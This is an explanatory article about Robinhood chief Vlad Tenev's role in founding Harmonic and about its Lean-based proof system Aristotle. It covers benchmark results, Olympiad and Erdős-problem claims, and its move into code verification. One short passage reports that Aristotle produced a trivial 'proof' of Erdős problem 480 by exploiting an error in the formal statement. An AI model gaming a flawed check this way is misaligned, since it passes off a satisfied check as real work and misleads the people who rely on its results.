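# Vlad Tenev's role at Harmonic while chief executive of Robinhood

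## Tenev's mathematical training and career before Harmonic

Vlad Tenev, a Bulgarian-American entrepreneur, is chief executive, president and chair of the board of Robinhood, a US brokerage whose app lets the general public trade shares without paying commission. He is also executive chairman of Harmonic, an AI company that he founded in 2023 with Tudor Achim, its chief executive. Harmonic's AI system, Aristotle, writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. Robinhood's April 2026 proxy statement, which it sends to shareholders before a meeting, lists both of Tenev's posts. Harmonic is not part of Robinhood, and Stanford Law School's 2026 speaker biography, *Vlad Tenev*, describes him as "separately" its executive chairman.

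### Stanford and UCLA

Tenev came to mathematics through physics. When he was seven, his father, an economist, gave him Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* and quizzed him on it in the evenings, according to *Trade Winds*, a profile by Index Ventures, one of Robinhood's first investors. Tenev told the Stripe co-founder John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint that in high school he reached the level of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which is two levels below the International Mathematical Olympiad. Strong students qualify for the examination through an earlier national contest, and its best scorers go on to the US olympiad, but only a handful of students represent their country at the international one.

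Tenev began at Stanford as a physics major, interested in string theory and the origin of the universe. In *Mathematical Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with both of Harmonic's founders, he recalled that the physicists kept sending him to the mathematics department. To understand general relativity, for instance, he first had to learn differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces. He ended up majoring in pure mathematics.

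Tenev said in September 2024 on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training Data* that Larry Guth supervised his undergraduate honors thesis. Guth is a geometer and now a professor at MIT. The Simons Foundation's *Larry Guth* credits him with major results in several branches of geometry. The dates in Guth's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) fit Tenev's account. It lists posts at Stanford from 2005 to 2008 and a course there for advanced undergraduates.

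The subject of Tenev's thesis is unclear. He did not name it in the interview, and the only undergraduate thesis listed on Guth's CV is by a student at Toronto, where Guth taught later. Tenev said that Guth's field interested him, so a reasonable guess is that the thesis was on geometry or a related part of analysis. Guth's papers from those years deal with topics such as the relation between the width of a space and its volume.

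Guth also suggested that Tenev look at UCLA, where Terence Tao teaches. Tao won the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, and at 24 became the youngest full professor in UCLA's history, according to the university's *Terence Tao*. Tenev did not explain Guth's reasons, but Guth's and Tao's interests overlapped. In 2010 Guth published a proof of one case of a conjecture named after Tao and two others.

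Tenev has given two compatible accounts of why he went to UCLA. On Cheeky Pint he said that he went to study with Tao. He told Index Ventures that he left Stanford during the 2008 financial crisis, applied for jobs in derivatives trading and at Google, and found that "nobody wanted to hire me". He went to graduate school because of the job market and chose UCLA because of Guth and Tao.

Tao taught the graduate analysis course that Tenev took in his first year. Analysis is the rigorous theory of limits, integrals and functions underlying calculus, and doctoral students in mathematics usually study it early. Tenev also did some reading with Tao, who lent him a signed book that Tenev has never returned. Tenev has not described Tao as his doctoral adviser.

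He soon had doubts about the career. Someone gave him *A Mathematician's Survival Guide*, a book on getting through the bureaucracy of a mathematics department, and he concluded from it that academic mathematics was "a job like any other job", with many duties besides research. Then Baiju Bhatt, a friend from a summer physics program at Stanford, called to propose that they start a trading firm. Tenev took a leave of absence and did not go back.

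### A dropout with a master's degree

Tenev said on the Sequoia podcast, "I am a dropout," and that he had done only one year at UCLA. But the biography in Robinhood's proxy statement lists a master's degree in mathematics from UCLA as well as his Stanford bachelor's degree. The UCLA Department of Mathematics (2019) called Tenev an alumnus when he gave its commencement address, and reprinted a biography that listed both degrees. The proxy statement is the stronger evidence because US securities law forbids false or misleading statements in such documents.

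The dates are consistent with both. The Stanford Daily's *Vlad Tenev ’08 apologizes to House Financial Services Committee over Robinhood controversy* (2021) puts him in the class of 2008, and he and Bhatt founded their first company in 2010. His year at UCLA fell between the two, most likely in the academic year 2008–09. Some online biographies date the master's degree to 2008, which would have given him a few months at most to earn it.

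Tenev probably earned his master's in the PhD program he dropped out of, though this is an inference, since neither he nor the department explains it in these accounts. American doctoral programs in mathematics usually take students straight from a bachelor's degree, and many award a master's to students who pass enough courses and examinations, even if they don't finish the doctorate. A year of full-time study can be enough, especially for someone who had already taken graduate-level classes, as Tenev had at Stanford. He seems to enjoy the dropout label, and told the Sequoia hosts it was "amazing" that he could claim it after grad school.

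Sonya Huang, an interview host, introduced Tenev as "an enormously talented mathematician". On The Cognitive Revolution, Tenev called himself a "former mathematician". He earned a pure mathematics degree at Stanford, wrote a thesis under a geometer who went on to win several of the field's main prizes, and spent a year as a doctoral student under Terence Tao at UCLA. This training is enough to follow a technical argument and to know how mathematicians work, but he did not have a research career. A mathematics doctorate usually takes about five years, with most of the original research done after the first, and Tenev describes doing coursework and guided reading at UCLA. He has since argued that mathematical skill carries over to other work, and offers himself as an example.

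### From trading software to Robinhood

Tenev and Bhatt's first company, Celeris, built software for high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. It did not succeed, and in early 2011 they abandoned it for Chronos Research, which sold trading software to banks and hedge funds and reached revenue of a few million dollars in about a year. Through this work they learned that electronic trading had become almost free for institutions, while individuals still paid about $10 a trade. They founded Robinhood in 2013 to close that gap. Tenev handled the underlying systems and Bhatt the design. The app opened to customers in December 2014, and by the end of 2019 the large American brokers had dropped their own commissions. The founders were co-chief executives until November 2020, when Tenev became sole chief executive.

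The GameStop crisis came less than three months later. Small investors, many of them encouraging each other on social media, were buying large amounts of stock in GameStop, a video-game retailer, and a few other companies. Share trades took two days to settle at the time, and until they settled, a broker had to keep a deposit with a clearinghouse, which stands between buyer and seller. Tenev (2021) gave Congress the figures in *Testimony of Vladimir Tenev*. Robinhood's required deposit was about $125 million on January 25. At 5:11 a.m. on January 28, the clearinghouse notified Robinhood of a shortfall of about $3 billion. Robinhood stopped its customers from buying the affected stocks but still let them sell. The clearinghouse then waived a surcharge of more than $2.2 billion, Robinhood paid in $737 million, and over about four days it raised $3.4 billion from investors. Many customers believed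 Robinhood had acted to protect hedge funds that were betting against GameStop. Tenev told the House Financial Services Committee that this was "absolutely false", and he apologized for what had happened.

The House Financial Services Committee's Democratic staff concluded in June 2022 that Robinhood had escaped default only because of the waiver, as Bloomberg Law's *Meme-Stock Probe Finds Robinhood Woes Were Worse Than It Let On* (2022) reported. Tenev's testimony had disclosed the waiver but had not presented the firm as close to default. The committee's Republican staff published a rebuttal the same day, *The Chairwoman’s Staff Report on the January 2021 Meme Stock Event* (2022). Its main point was that the core infrastructure of the securities market had held up, which does not establish how close Robinhood itself came to failing. Robinhood had gone public in July 2021 at $38 a share,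 and in 2022 the price fell below $10 and Tenev cut more than 1,000 jobs. When he co-founded Harmonic the next year, he was the sole chief executive and the chair of a listed, closely regulated brokerage that was still recovering.

### Lean and formal verification

The mathematics Tenev learned at UCLA hardly involved computers. He recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that he used one to type up his work and did all his thinking at a board. He took up Lean, the programming language Aristotle uses for its proofs, only when he and Achim were planning Harmonic.

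Leonardo de Moura, a computer scientist now at Amazon, created Lean for formal verification, which uses machine-checked logic to prove that a program meets its specification. These proofs are mathematical, and mathematicians found that Lean could check their theorems too. As Achim explained to Sequoia Capital, a theorem in Lean is written as a function, which takes inputs and returns an output. Every input and output has a type, which specifies what kind of thing it is. The input types are the theorem's assumptions, and the output type is its conclusion.

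Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number. In Lean the theorem and its proof can look like this:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨a, ha⟩, ⟨b, hb⟩ => ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, m and n. The second line contains the assumptions. `hm` is evidence that m = 2a for some number a, and `hn` is evidence that n = 2b for some number b. The third line, after the colon, is the output type, the claim that m + n = 2c for some c. The last two lines are the proof. They extract a and b from the evidence and use a + b as c. `omega`, Lean's built-in procedure for simple whole-number arithmetic, then confirms that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b).

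When Lean compiles this program, it checks that the body produces a value of the declared type from the inputs. If it does, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and the compiled program is the proof. If the programmer had written a × b instead of a + b, Lean would have reported an error. It would also report an error if one of the assumptions were missing, since the proof would then have no b to use.

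A small core program, the kernel, does the final checking. On The Cognitive Revolution, Achim compared it to a referee looking up each move in a list of chess moves in the rule book. The rules are Lean's underlying logic and three short axioms, one of which lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty set. Instead of starting from these rules, most proofs build on Mathlib, a large, free library of known mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean. A new proof can use an old theorem from the library much as a program calls existing code.

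A mathematician who receives a long proof on paper must find other specialists willing to work through it, which can take years. Lean's kernel applies the same test to every Lean proof, whether the writer was a professor, an amateur or an AI. Tenev said that readers must still trust that the kernel has no bug and that whoever wrote the theorem down stated it properly.

The second condition is harder to meet. If you replace every 2 in the example with a 4, the program still compiles, but it proves something about multiples of four. Lean cannot detect that the author meant even numbers. Similarly, a proof that software meets its specification is only as good as the specification, and a person still has to read that and decide whether it describes the right behavior.

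## How Harmonic was founded and presented to the public, 2023 to 2024

Tenev and Achim founded Harmonic after both had become fascinated by the idea of using AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, according to *Solving the AI Reasoning Gap* (2024) by Jan Hammer, a partner at Index Ventures, which invested in Harmonic. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize for its solution. According to Harmonic's website, the company began with a question that "two founders asked on the same day". The Generalist's interview with Achim, *How a 20-Person Startup Won Gold at the Math Olympiad*, has a chapter on how the pair found that they "shared the same impossible dream". In all three accounts, both men had the idea. It is less clear how they knew each other, and neither explained it when they told Sequoia Capital about the company's origins.

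### What each founder brought

Achim had the experience in AI. He has a computer science degree from Carnegie Mellon, according to SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley. He worked on machine learning at the question-and-answer site Quora, began a doctorate at Stanford, and dropped out to co-found Helm.ai, an autonomous-driving company, where he was chief technology officer. In 2015 and 2016, he and a friend discussed whether reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, could prove theorems.

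Tenev's best-documented contribution is money. Axios' *AI+* reported on June 10, 2024, when Harmonic had 15 staff, that he was "leading the funding" and had "quietly been helping build" the company for a year. It said he had no operational role and did not say how much he put in.

Tenev recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that he and Achim planned the business together and chose early on between working with formal proofs and ordinary written ones. He asked a mathematician friend at MIT whether AI would upend the profession, and the friend replied that mathematics had always changed. By September 2024, both founders sat on Harmonic's board with Andrew Reed, a Sequoia partner.

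Tenev's part in finding investors and staff has to be inferred. The Information's *Sequoia Capital Has Discussed Funding AI Reasoning Startup Cofounded by Robinhood CEO* (2024) listed Quora founder Adam D'Angelo, Yuri Milner of DST Global and Micky Malka of Ribbit Capital as early investors. D'Angelo probably came through Achim, who had worked at Quora. Index Ventures and Sequoia, which invested later, both already knew Tenev, and that very likely helped. According to Hammer, the founding team had experience from Helm.ai, Quora and Robinhood, but this may describe only the two founders' own careers. None of these accounts attributes a particular hire to Tenev.

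### Why they started in 2023

Achim gave Sequoia two reasons for the timing. The first was the progress of language models. A player in the board game Go chooses among a limited number of points, but the next step of a proof can be almost anything. When Achim first considered the problem, no AI system was good at choosing from an unlimited range of moves. Language models can at least propose a plausible next step.

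The second reason was Lean and its library Mathlib, which an AI could build on. Lean 4 was officially released in September 2023. Tenev gave a similar explanation. He regarded Lean 3 as little better than test software, and said that Lean 4 came out in about the same month that the company started. OpenAI's GPT-4 had also just come out. Tenev distinguished mathematicians who invent something new every five or ten years from those who read everything and quickly apply known tricks to new areas. He thought AI was already fairly good at the second kind of work.

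Achim also described a "founding thought experiment". In 2023, AI models were as bad at high school mathematics as they had been at elementary school mathematics a year earlier. He imagined someone asking a model ten years later to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and getting back 100,000 pages. Achim said the pages would belong in the trash, since they would probably contain a mistake and nobody could understand them anyway. Lean would find the mistake, but it would help less with understanding the proof. A reader can look up every definition in a Lean proof, as Achim pointed out, but would still have 100,000 pages to read.

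### The launch in June 2024

Tenev announced Harmonic on Twitter on June 10, 2024. His post, quoted in Benzinga's *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev Announces Launch Of Harmonic AI Research Lab*, defined mathematical superintelligence as AI whose mathematical reasoning is "greater than that of all humans". That could mean better than any one person or better than everyone together. A New York Times article that September, which ran in The Star as *Is math the path to chatbots that don’t make stuff up?* (2024), reported that Tenev wanted the more ambitious version, a system as smart as all the world's mathematicians combined.

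In the post, Tenev presented mathematics as the cure for hallucination. He wrote that early humans invented mathematics to define and agree on a common truth, and he gave this as a reason he had pursued a PhD.

Harmonic's press release named Tenev as the company's backer in its headline and first sentence, and as a co-founder further down. Harmonic claimed that mathematical superintelligence "guarantees accuracy and eliminates hallucinations commonly found in other AI systems". Tenev, quoted in the release, also argued that a system based on mathematics has a guaranteed basis for accuracy. Achim named aerospace, cars and medical technology as likely uses. He told Axios that AI would soon write more code than people could check.

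By Tenev's definition, mathematical superintelligence did not exist yet. Harmonic had an early version of Aristotle, which it had tested on MiniF2F, a set of 488 problems ranging up to International Mathematical Olympiad level. The press release reported a success rate of 83% "when aided with computer algebra systems", which are programs that manipulate equations. Harmonic's launch post also gave a rate of 63% without that help, when the whole proof had to be in Lean.

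Harmonic explained in the post that its staff had rewritten the problems by hand in Lean 4 and divided them again at random, with 392 for training, 48 for validation and 48 for a final test. The original benchmark had two halves of 244. The two success rates correspond to 40 and 30 problems out of 48, so each problem was worth about two percentage points. The smaller test set and Aristotle's training on problems from the same collection make its score hard to compare with those of earlier systems.

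Rute and Myers (2024) discussed the result the next day on the Lean community's public chat. Jason Rute had "suspicions" about Aristotle but liked the idea of adding computer algebra. He wondered what Harmonic meant by letting the outside programs solve small subproblems "in a trusted way". Harmonic probably meant that Aristotle accepted their answers without a Lean proof. Such answers are usually right, but many algebra programs simplify x/x to 1, which is wrong when x is zero. Rute thought that translating these steps into Lean was probably just an engineering problem. Until someone did that, the higher score included proofs that Lean had not fully checked. Harmonic used that score in a press release about guaranteed accuracy.

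A month later, in *One month in*, Harmonic reported a score of 90% on MiniF2F and published its revised version of the problems so that others could inspect the changes.

### From mathematics to general reasoning

Harmonic was betting that an AI trained on mathematics would also become good at other things. Achim told Sequoia Capital that people who are very good at mathematics tend to do well in other quantitative subjects, and that he expected the same of AI.

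Tenev offered himself as an example. His seventh-grade teacher told the class that mathematics would make them good at other things. His classmates doubted it, but he believed it and kept taking harder courses. At Stanford he took perhaps one computer science class. When he became an entrepreneur about five years later, he found code and contracts easy to pick up because their logic was simple compared with abstract algebra. His "intuition" was that the same should hold for AI.

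This is weak evidence even about people. Someone able to finish a mathematics degree at Stanford might have learned to code just as quickly after studying physics or philosophy. Podcasts also tend not to interview mathematics graduates who failed in business. Generalizing from Tenev to AI is harder still, because a mathematics student also learns from reading, talking and handling money, while a system trained only on Lean proofs has no exposure to things like contracts. Achim said in 2026 that Harmonic sometimes starts from models that already have general training. This supplies the missing knowledge, but it also makes it hard to tell how much of any wider ability comes from the mathematics.

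Achim called it an "open secret" in the AI industry that training a model on a lot of code improves its scores on reasoning tests. This shows skill carrying over from one formal subject, but many reasoning tests consist of mathematics and logic puzzles, which are similar to code. The founders disagreed about how far the effect would extend. Tenev thought it could eventually include even history essays, and Achim answered, "We'll see." In 2026 Achim still limited it to quantitative and logical questions.

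Because Lean can check any proof, Harmonic can reward the system for correct proofs during training without relying on anyone's opinion. Achim acknowledged that Lean shows whether a proof is correct, but not whether the system is getting closer to one. If Aristotle makes a thousand attempts at a hard theorem and Lean rejects them all, the results don't show which attempt was nearly right.

Tenev's answer was to work up from easier problems. The system splits a hard problem into smaller pieces, learns to solve those, and then moves on to longer problems. He proposed measuring a problem's difficulty by the number of lines of Lean in its solution. This is a rough measure at best, because a short proof may depend on a new idea and a long one may consist of routine cases. Also, nobody knows how long a proof will be before finding it.

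The founders concluded from this that the system could keep improving without human graders. Pat Grady, one of the Sequoia hosts, put this idea to them, and Achim added that mathematics has no upper limit. A Go program that plays against itself eventually reaches the best possible strategy and stops improving, but there are always harder theorems. Tenev argued that AI companies were running out of text from the internet, and that the quality of that text limited how smart a model could get. A system that produced its own checked proofs would avoid both problems.

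The claim about graders has held up. Achim said in 2026 that Harmonic had used essentially no expert review of proofs in training. But Aristotle still depended on Mathlib's volunteers, and Tenev said gaps in the library, such as how little geometry it contained, slowed progress. Harmonic's researchers also used their judgment to discourage brute-force solutions that would work on easy problems but fail on hard ones.

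Results from other companies show that the method works but is not the only one that does. In July 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaProof, which also learns from checked proofs, and a separate system that solved the geometry problem without Lean, as Kevin Buzzard noted on the Lean chat (Jiang, Buzzard and Macbeth, 2024). A year later OpenAI reached gold-medal level using general reinforcement learning and no formal verification, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Lean was therefore not necessary for that level of skill, but it does produce proofs that nobody has to check line by line.

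### What a checked proof guarantees

Achim was more careful than the press release. He told the New York Times that if Aristotle can output an answer, it is "basically guaranteed to be correct". That guarantee covers only the problems it answers, and a system that solves 63% of its test problems has no checked answer for the rest. Achim has also said that the part of Aristotle that suggests intermediate steps in ordinary language gets an enormous number of them wrong, but Lean catches false steps before they end up in a finished proof.

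This works well when the question is easy to state precisely. In a demonstration for the Times, Achim asked Aristotle about the smallest number in each row of a 10-by-10 table and the largest number in each column. Can the largest of the row minimums exceed the smallest of the column maximums? It cannot, because every row crosses every column at a cell whose number is at least as large as the row's minimum and no larger than the column's maximum. Aristotle answered correctly and produced a proof.

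Now suppose that a bank wants to know whether its software can let a customer overdraw an account, and someone writes the question in Lean like this:

```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the proof, which has no error, but the theorem gives the bank the wrong answer. It uses `Nat`, which stands for the natural numbers. These do not go below zero, and Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero. If a customer with $30 takes out $50, the balance is $0 according to the theorem but minus $20 in reality. If the theorem had used `Int`, for whole numbers including negative ones, it would have been false and no proof would exist.

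Many contest problems require finding all numbers with some property, but a theorem in Lean has to include its answer. Lean's check therefore comes out the same whether the system found the answer itself or received it from people. Heather Macbeth asked in the chat about AlphaProof which of these had happened. DeepMind had written that AlphaProof determined the answers.

In July 2024 Harmonic gave Aristotle an interface that translates questions from ordinary language into Lean. The AI now wrote both the statement to be proved and the proof, so a user who could not read Lean could not easily tell whether the statement matched the question. That September Tenev told Sequoia that this kind of translation was not yet reliable for everyday situations, such as a baseball team throwing balls to each other. He later recalled that the first version of Aristotle, if asked to prove that "all is love",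 would build a theory around the phrase and give a correct proof that it was probably true. A later version declined the request as philosophical.

Many chatbot hallucinations, such as an invented quotation or a wrong date, are not mathematical. "Once you step out of the mathematical realm, things are very different," Angela Fan, a research scientist at Meta, told the Times. DeepMind's David Silver replied that an AI can also check claims against the physical world, for example by comparing a claim about the speed of sound with measurements. These checks may work, but they would take instruments and experiments, because a proof in Lean could not settle such claims.

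Harmonic nevertheless repeated the phrase "guarantees accuracy" in its funding announcement that September. Hammer, whose firm was investing in the company, gave a fairer description the same month, writing that Aristotle's design would "mitigate" hallucinations.

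## Tenev's promotion of Harmonic in 2025 and 2026

In Harmonic's first year in public, the main evidence for its AI was a score on 48 test problems that its own staff had rewritten. Tenev had a stronger result to promote in July 2025, when Harmonic announced on a livestream that its model, Aristotle, had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The company also opened a waiting list for an Aristotle phone app and called Aristotle the only AI model "built from the ground up to be hallucination-free".

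### The Olympiad result

Aristotle solved five of the six problems, and a human contestant needed full marks on five to win gold. No human judge marked its work. Harmonic's technical report, *Aristotle* (2025), counts a problem as solved only if Lean accepted a complete proof. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and its solution also had to pass a machine check. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same level with solutions in ordinary language, which human judges read. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached it with formal proofs, so Harmonic was right to describe itself only as "among the first" with a formally verified result.

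Olympiad judges give part marks for a good idea, while an unfinished Lean proof earns nothing. But Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, and Harmonic's staff wrote those statements by hand, though they did not supply the answers. In problem 3, for example, contestants had to find an unknown constant. A language model proposed candidates, and Aristotle proved that the right one was 4. Heather Macbeth had raised this point about AlphaProof a year earlier. Harmonic published its statements and proofs, so anyone who reads Lean can check that the statements match the original problems.

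Aristotle first writes a proof in ordinary language and breaks it into lemmas, which are small intermediate theorems. It translates these into Lean and corrects any that produce error messages. A search program then tries to prove each lemma step by step. When a step splits a proof into cases that must all be proved, the program starts with the case that looks hardest, so it finds out early if the plan will fail. It also tries to disprove each claim to rule out false lemmas. If the main theorem is still unproved, Aristotle keeps the lemmas it has proved, writes new ones and tries again.

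For the Olympiad, Harmonic ran many copies of this process with a model of more than 200 billion parameters, and retrained the model on its own attempts along the way. Users of the phone app presumably get less computing power.

Problem 4, about infinite sequences of whole numbers, shows why Lean is useful. Aristotle's ordinary-language proof confused sequences that fall at some point with sequences that keep falling, and argued that a strictly decreasing sequence could eventually become constant. A human reader could easily miss this error in a long proof. Aristotle corrected it when translating the argument into Lean. "Hallucination-free" is therefore a fair description of Aristotle's finished proofs, but not of its drafts or its translations of users' plain-English questions.

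Tenev remarked that the AI is better at mathematics than he is. This is a modest claim for contest problems, since he never reached the Olympiad. The technical report's title page credits "The Harmonic Team", but *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) lists 23 authors for the report in its bibliography, including Tenev. The names are in alphabetical order, so their order doesn't indicate what he contributed.

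According to the report, Aristotle also worked through a few chapters of a Lean version of an analysis textbook by Terence Tao, Tenev's former teacher. It found four exercises that were false as written and produced a counterexample to each.

### Erdős problem 124

Tenev was less careful at the end of November 2025, the month in which Harmonic raised $120 million. He posted on X that Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 by itself, citing a 1996 paper as the problem's source and saying it had been open for nearly 30 years. "Mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute," he added, as Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025) reported.

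The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left behind a huge number of open problems, which the English mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. They have become a favorite test for AI and what Quanta Magazine (2026) called "a series of PR coups" for technology companies. The problems vary widely in difficulty.

In Problem 124, Erdős asked whether every whole number can be made by adding powers of a given set of bases, using each power of each base at most once. He asked this for any set of bases, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, where d stands for each base in turn. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition because 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 add up to exactly 1. Their powers in order of size are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on, with a 1 for each base.

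The answer is yes. Suppose that the entries so far add up to S and can make every number up to S. If the next entry, x, is no larger than S + 1, then adding it to the old sums makes every number up to S + x. So it is enough to show that x is never larger than S + 1. When the list reaches x, the next unused power of each base d is at least x. By the geometric series formula, the smaller powers of d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So S is at least x − 1, which means x is no larger than S + 1.

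The 1996 paper, by Erdős and three co-authors, poses a harder problem by removing the 1s, and possibly more of the small powers, from the list. Without the 1s, the powers of 3, 4 and 7 cannot make 1, 2, 5 or 6, and the question is whether the list of missing numbers ever ends. The bases must also have no common factor. If they were all even, for instance, their powers could make only even numbers without the 1s. The short argument above fails here because it needs the 1s to start.

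In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's public chat, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether Aristotle's result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to check that the Lean statement matched Erdős's question and that nobody had already solved it. Bloom then confirmed the proof was correct but said it solved the easier version, which Erdős had posed alone in two "reasonably obscure" collections in 1997. He compared it to a competition problem and said he would not be surprised if it had appeared in a competition, in which case Aristotle might have seen it in training. He also objected to the talk of 30 years, because he had put the problem on his website without trying to solve it and doubted that many others had tried.

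Boris Alexeev, the mathematician who ran Aristotle on the problem, agreed that it had solved "a" version but not "the" version. Tao classed the result as low-hanging fruit. Erdős had left out a key condition in two of his three statements of the problem, and without that condition the result follows from a known theorem. Nobody noticed this until Aristotle was run on the problem and found the proof within hours.

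Tenev was right that Aristotle had found and checked the proof without help, but the 30-year-old problem in the paper he cited was still open. The mistake matters because the version Aristotle solved is consistent with what it had already shown it could do at the Olympiad. Joseph Myers pointed out in the chat that the easiest unsolved problems overlap in difficulty with the hardest competition problems.

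Harmonic soon claimed on its news page that a test version of Aristotle had solved "multiple open Erdos problems". The mathematical physicist John Baez counted three. For one, number 480, Aristotle had found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the Lean statement. Bloom said another, number 481, was also "definitely on the easy end", and he expected the AI of the time to fail on almost all the rest. Myers suggested running AI systems on every problem in a public collection and reporting the failures as well as the successes.

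A stronger result came in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) described the problem as the first on Bloom's website that mathematicians regard as fully resolved by AI working autonomously. But the AI combined Aristotle with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and Tao later noted that the methods were very similar to those in an earlier paper.

### "The world's first autonomous mathematician"

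In March 2026 Harmonic released Aristotle Agent, which can take a problem in plain English, translate it into Lean and work on it for up to 24 hours. Tenev wrote on X, "Say hello to the world's first autonomous mathematician," and added that the agent was free for now. Harmonic said the system ranked first on the ProofBench test, 15% ahead of its closest competitor.

ProofBench is a reasonable test of part of this claim. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, runs it on 100 private problems, which systems are unlikely to have seen in training. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that the problems are at advanced undergraduate or graduate level. Lean's checker passes or fails each proof, with no partial credit. Vals AI's *ProofBench* page leaves Aristotle out of its speed and cost charts because Vals has no figures for either. The ranking shows that Aristotle proved more theorems than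 its rivals, but a rival might have done better with the same time and money.

Each ProofBench problem also comes with its Lean statement, so Aristotle did not have to translate anything. Nor did it have to decide what was worth proving, which is a large part of a mathematician's job. Timothy Chow had made a similar point in the chat about problem 124. He argued that competition problems reward ingenuity with the tools at hand, but that a computer would also need to plan large projects and come up with good conjectures to excel at research.

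*Positivity and negativity for h-bases for n* (2026) gives a better idea of how Aristotle works with mathematicians. Three people wrote the paper, which is about sets of numbers from which you can make every whole number up to n by adding h members. Two of them, one a Harmonic employee, used Aristotle to get the first proofs of the paper's comparison results, and Aristotle found these proofs on its own. The third, Melvyn Nathanson, studied the proofs, asked Aristotle to explain its reasoning, and then developed new proofs that borrowed some of its methods.

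### From theorems to code

Harmonic had always meant to go beyond mathematics. Its page *The AI agent that proves software correct*, online by May 2026, already offered Aristotle for checking software and hardware. On October 27, Harmonic announced that it could verify programs in C, the language used for much of the world's basic software, and chip designs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The announcement was timely because researchers had recently used AI to find critical bugs in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, as KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* noted.

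Harmonic's product page, *Aristotle*, uses the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software made public in 2014. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and get back whatever was next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords. To rule this out, a programmer can ask Aristotle to prove that "the response is never longer than the request."

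A compiler first turns the C code into Lean. It uses fixed rules and no AI, so the same code always gives the same result. It also uses separation logic, a way to track which parts of memory each piece of a program can touch. If the programmer has written the requirement into the code as an assertion, the compiler translates that too. Otherwise, Aristotle turns the English sentence into a theorem. Aristotle then searches for a proof, and Lean checks every step. A successful proof covers every possible request, not just the ones someone thought to try in ordinary testing.

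This promise is narrower than "hallucination-free" and easier to defend. Harmonic says that a result "never rests on the AI being right", which is true of the proof but less true of a requirement that Aristotle has written from an English description. EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) says only that Aristotle checks "specified" requirements.

Harmonic, which sells Aristotle, reports two case studies of its use. In one, Aristotle found bugs in a chip design by the company Tensordyne that appeared only after 110,000 clock cycles, so ordinary simulation could easily miss them. In the other, it made parts of LibTomMath, a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers, 31% to 38% faster and proved that the new code met the same specification as the old.

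The third example comes from a user, the US fusion laboratory DIII-D. It said Aristotle had rebuilt some of the software that controls its reactor in four hours, from a single research paper and a 254-word prompt. EconoTimes traced this claim to an abstract from General Atomics, which runs the laboratory, and called the work an "exercise", which suggests the new code was not yet controlling the reactor.

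### Tenev as a promoter

Tenev's most obvious contribution as a promoter is an audience. The headline of the October Reuters story that KSL carried identified Harmonic as the "Robinhood CEO's AI startup", although the story was about verifying C and Verilog and did not quote him. Few companies that sell formal verification get a general news story about a new programming language. But some online commenters dismissed the post about problem 124 as a brokerage boss's attempt to raise money, and a less famous founder's post might have drawn less scorn.

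Tenev talks about Harmonic in two kinds of interview. On business podcasts such as Cheeky Pint, 20VC, The Knowledge Project and TBPN, the main subject is Robinhood, and Harmonic is one topic among several, coming last on Cheeky Pint. These shows reach investors and entrepreneurs who would probably not listen to an hour on theorem proving, but they leave little time for difficult questions about it.

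In joint interviews, Tenev and Achim mainly discuss the technology and split the answers between them. When The Cognitive Revolution's host, Nathan Labenz, asked what mathematics is, Achim answered that it is reasoning, the process of breaking an explanation into steps that others can check. Tenev recalled starting out in physics, wanting to know whether all the forces of nature had once been a single force. He then argued that mathematics is useful because it helps people understand physics, which helps them understand engineering, which gives them things like flight, transistors and GPS.

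This is easy to follow and makes an abstract product sound useful. It also leaves out that physicists had to test their theories by experiment before anyone could build on them. Achim discussed Lean's types and axioms and made the boldest prediction. He imagined a future in which every physical phenomenon has several competing explanations that only increasingly exotic experiments could tell apart. Labenz said this left him briefly speechless.

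Tenev is more careful in long interviews than on X. He has told podcast hosts about the gaps in Lean's library, the need to trust its kernel and the difficulty of translating everyday questions. His posts on problem 124 and the "autonomous mathematician" were much less guarded. Far more people probably saw the posts than listened to the interviews.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

Tenev made his most testable prediction in September 2024, when he said on Sequoia's podcast that a 43% chance of AI solving the next Millennium Prize problem was too low. Sequoia's summary of the episode put such results five to ten years away. In autumn 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic settled two of the problems: the Riemann hypothesis and the question of whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions.

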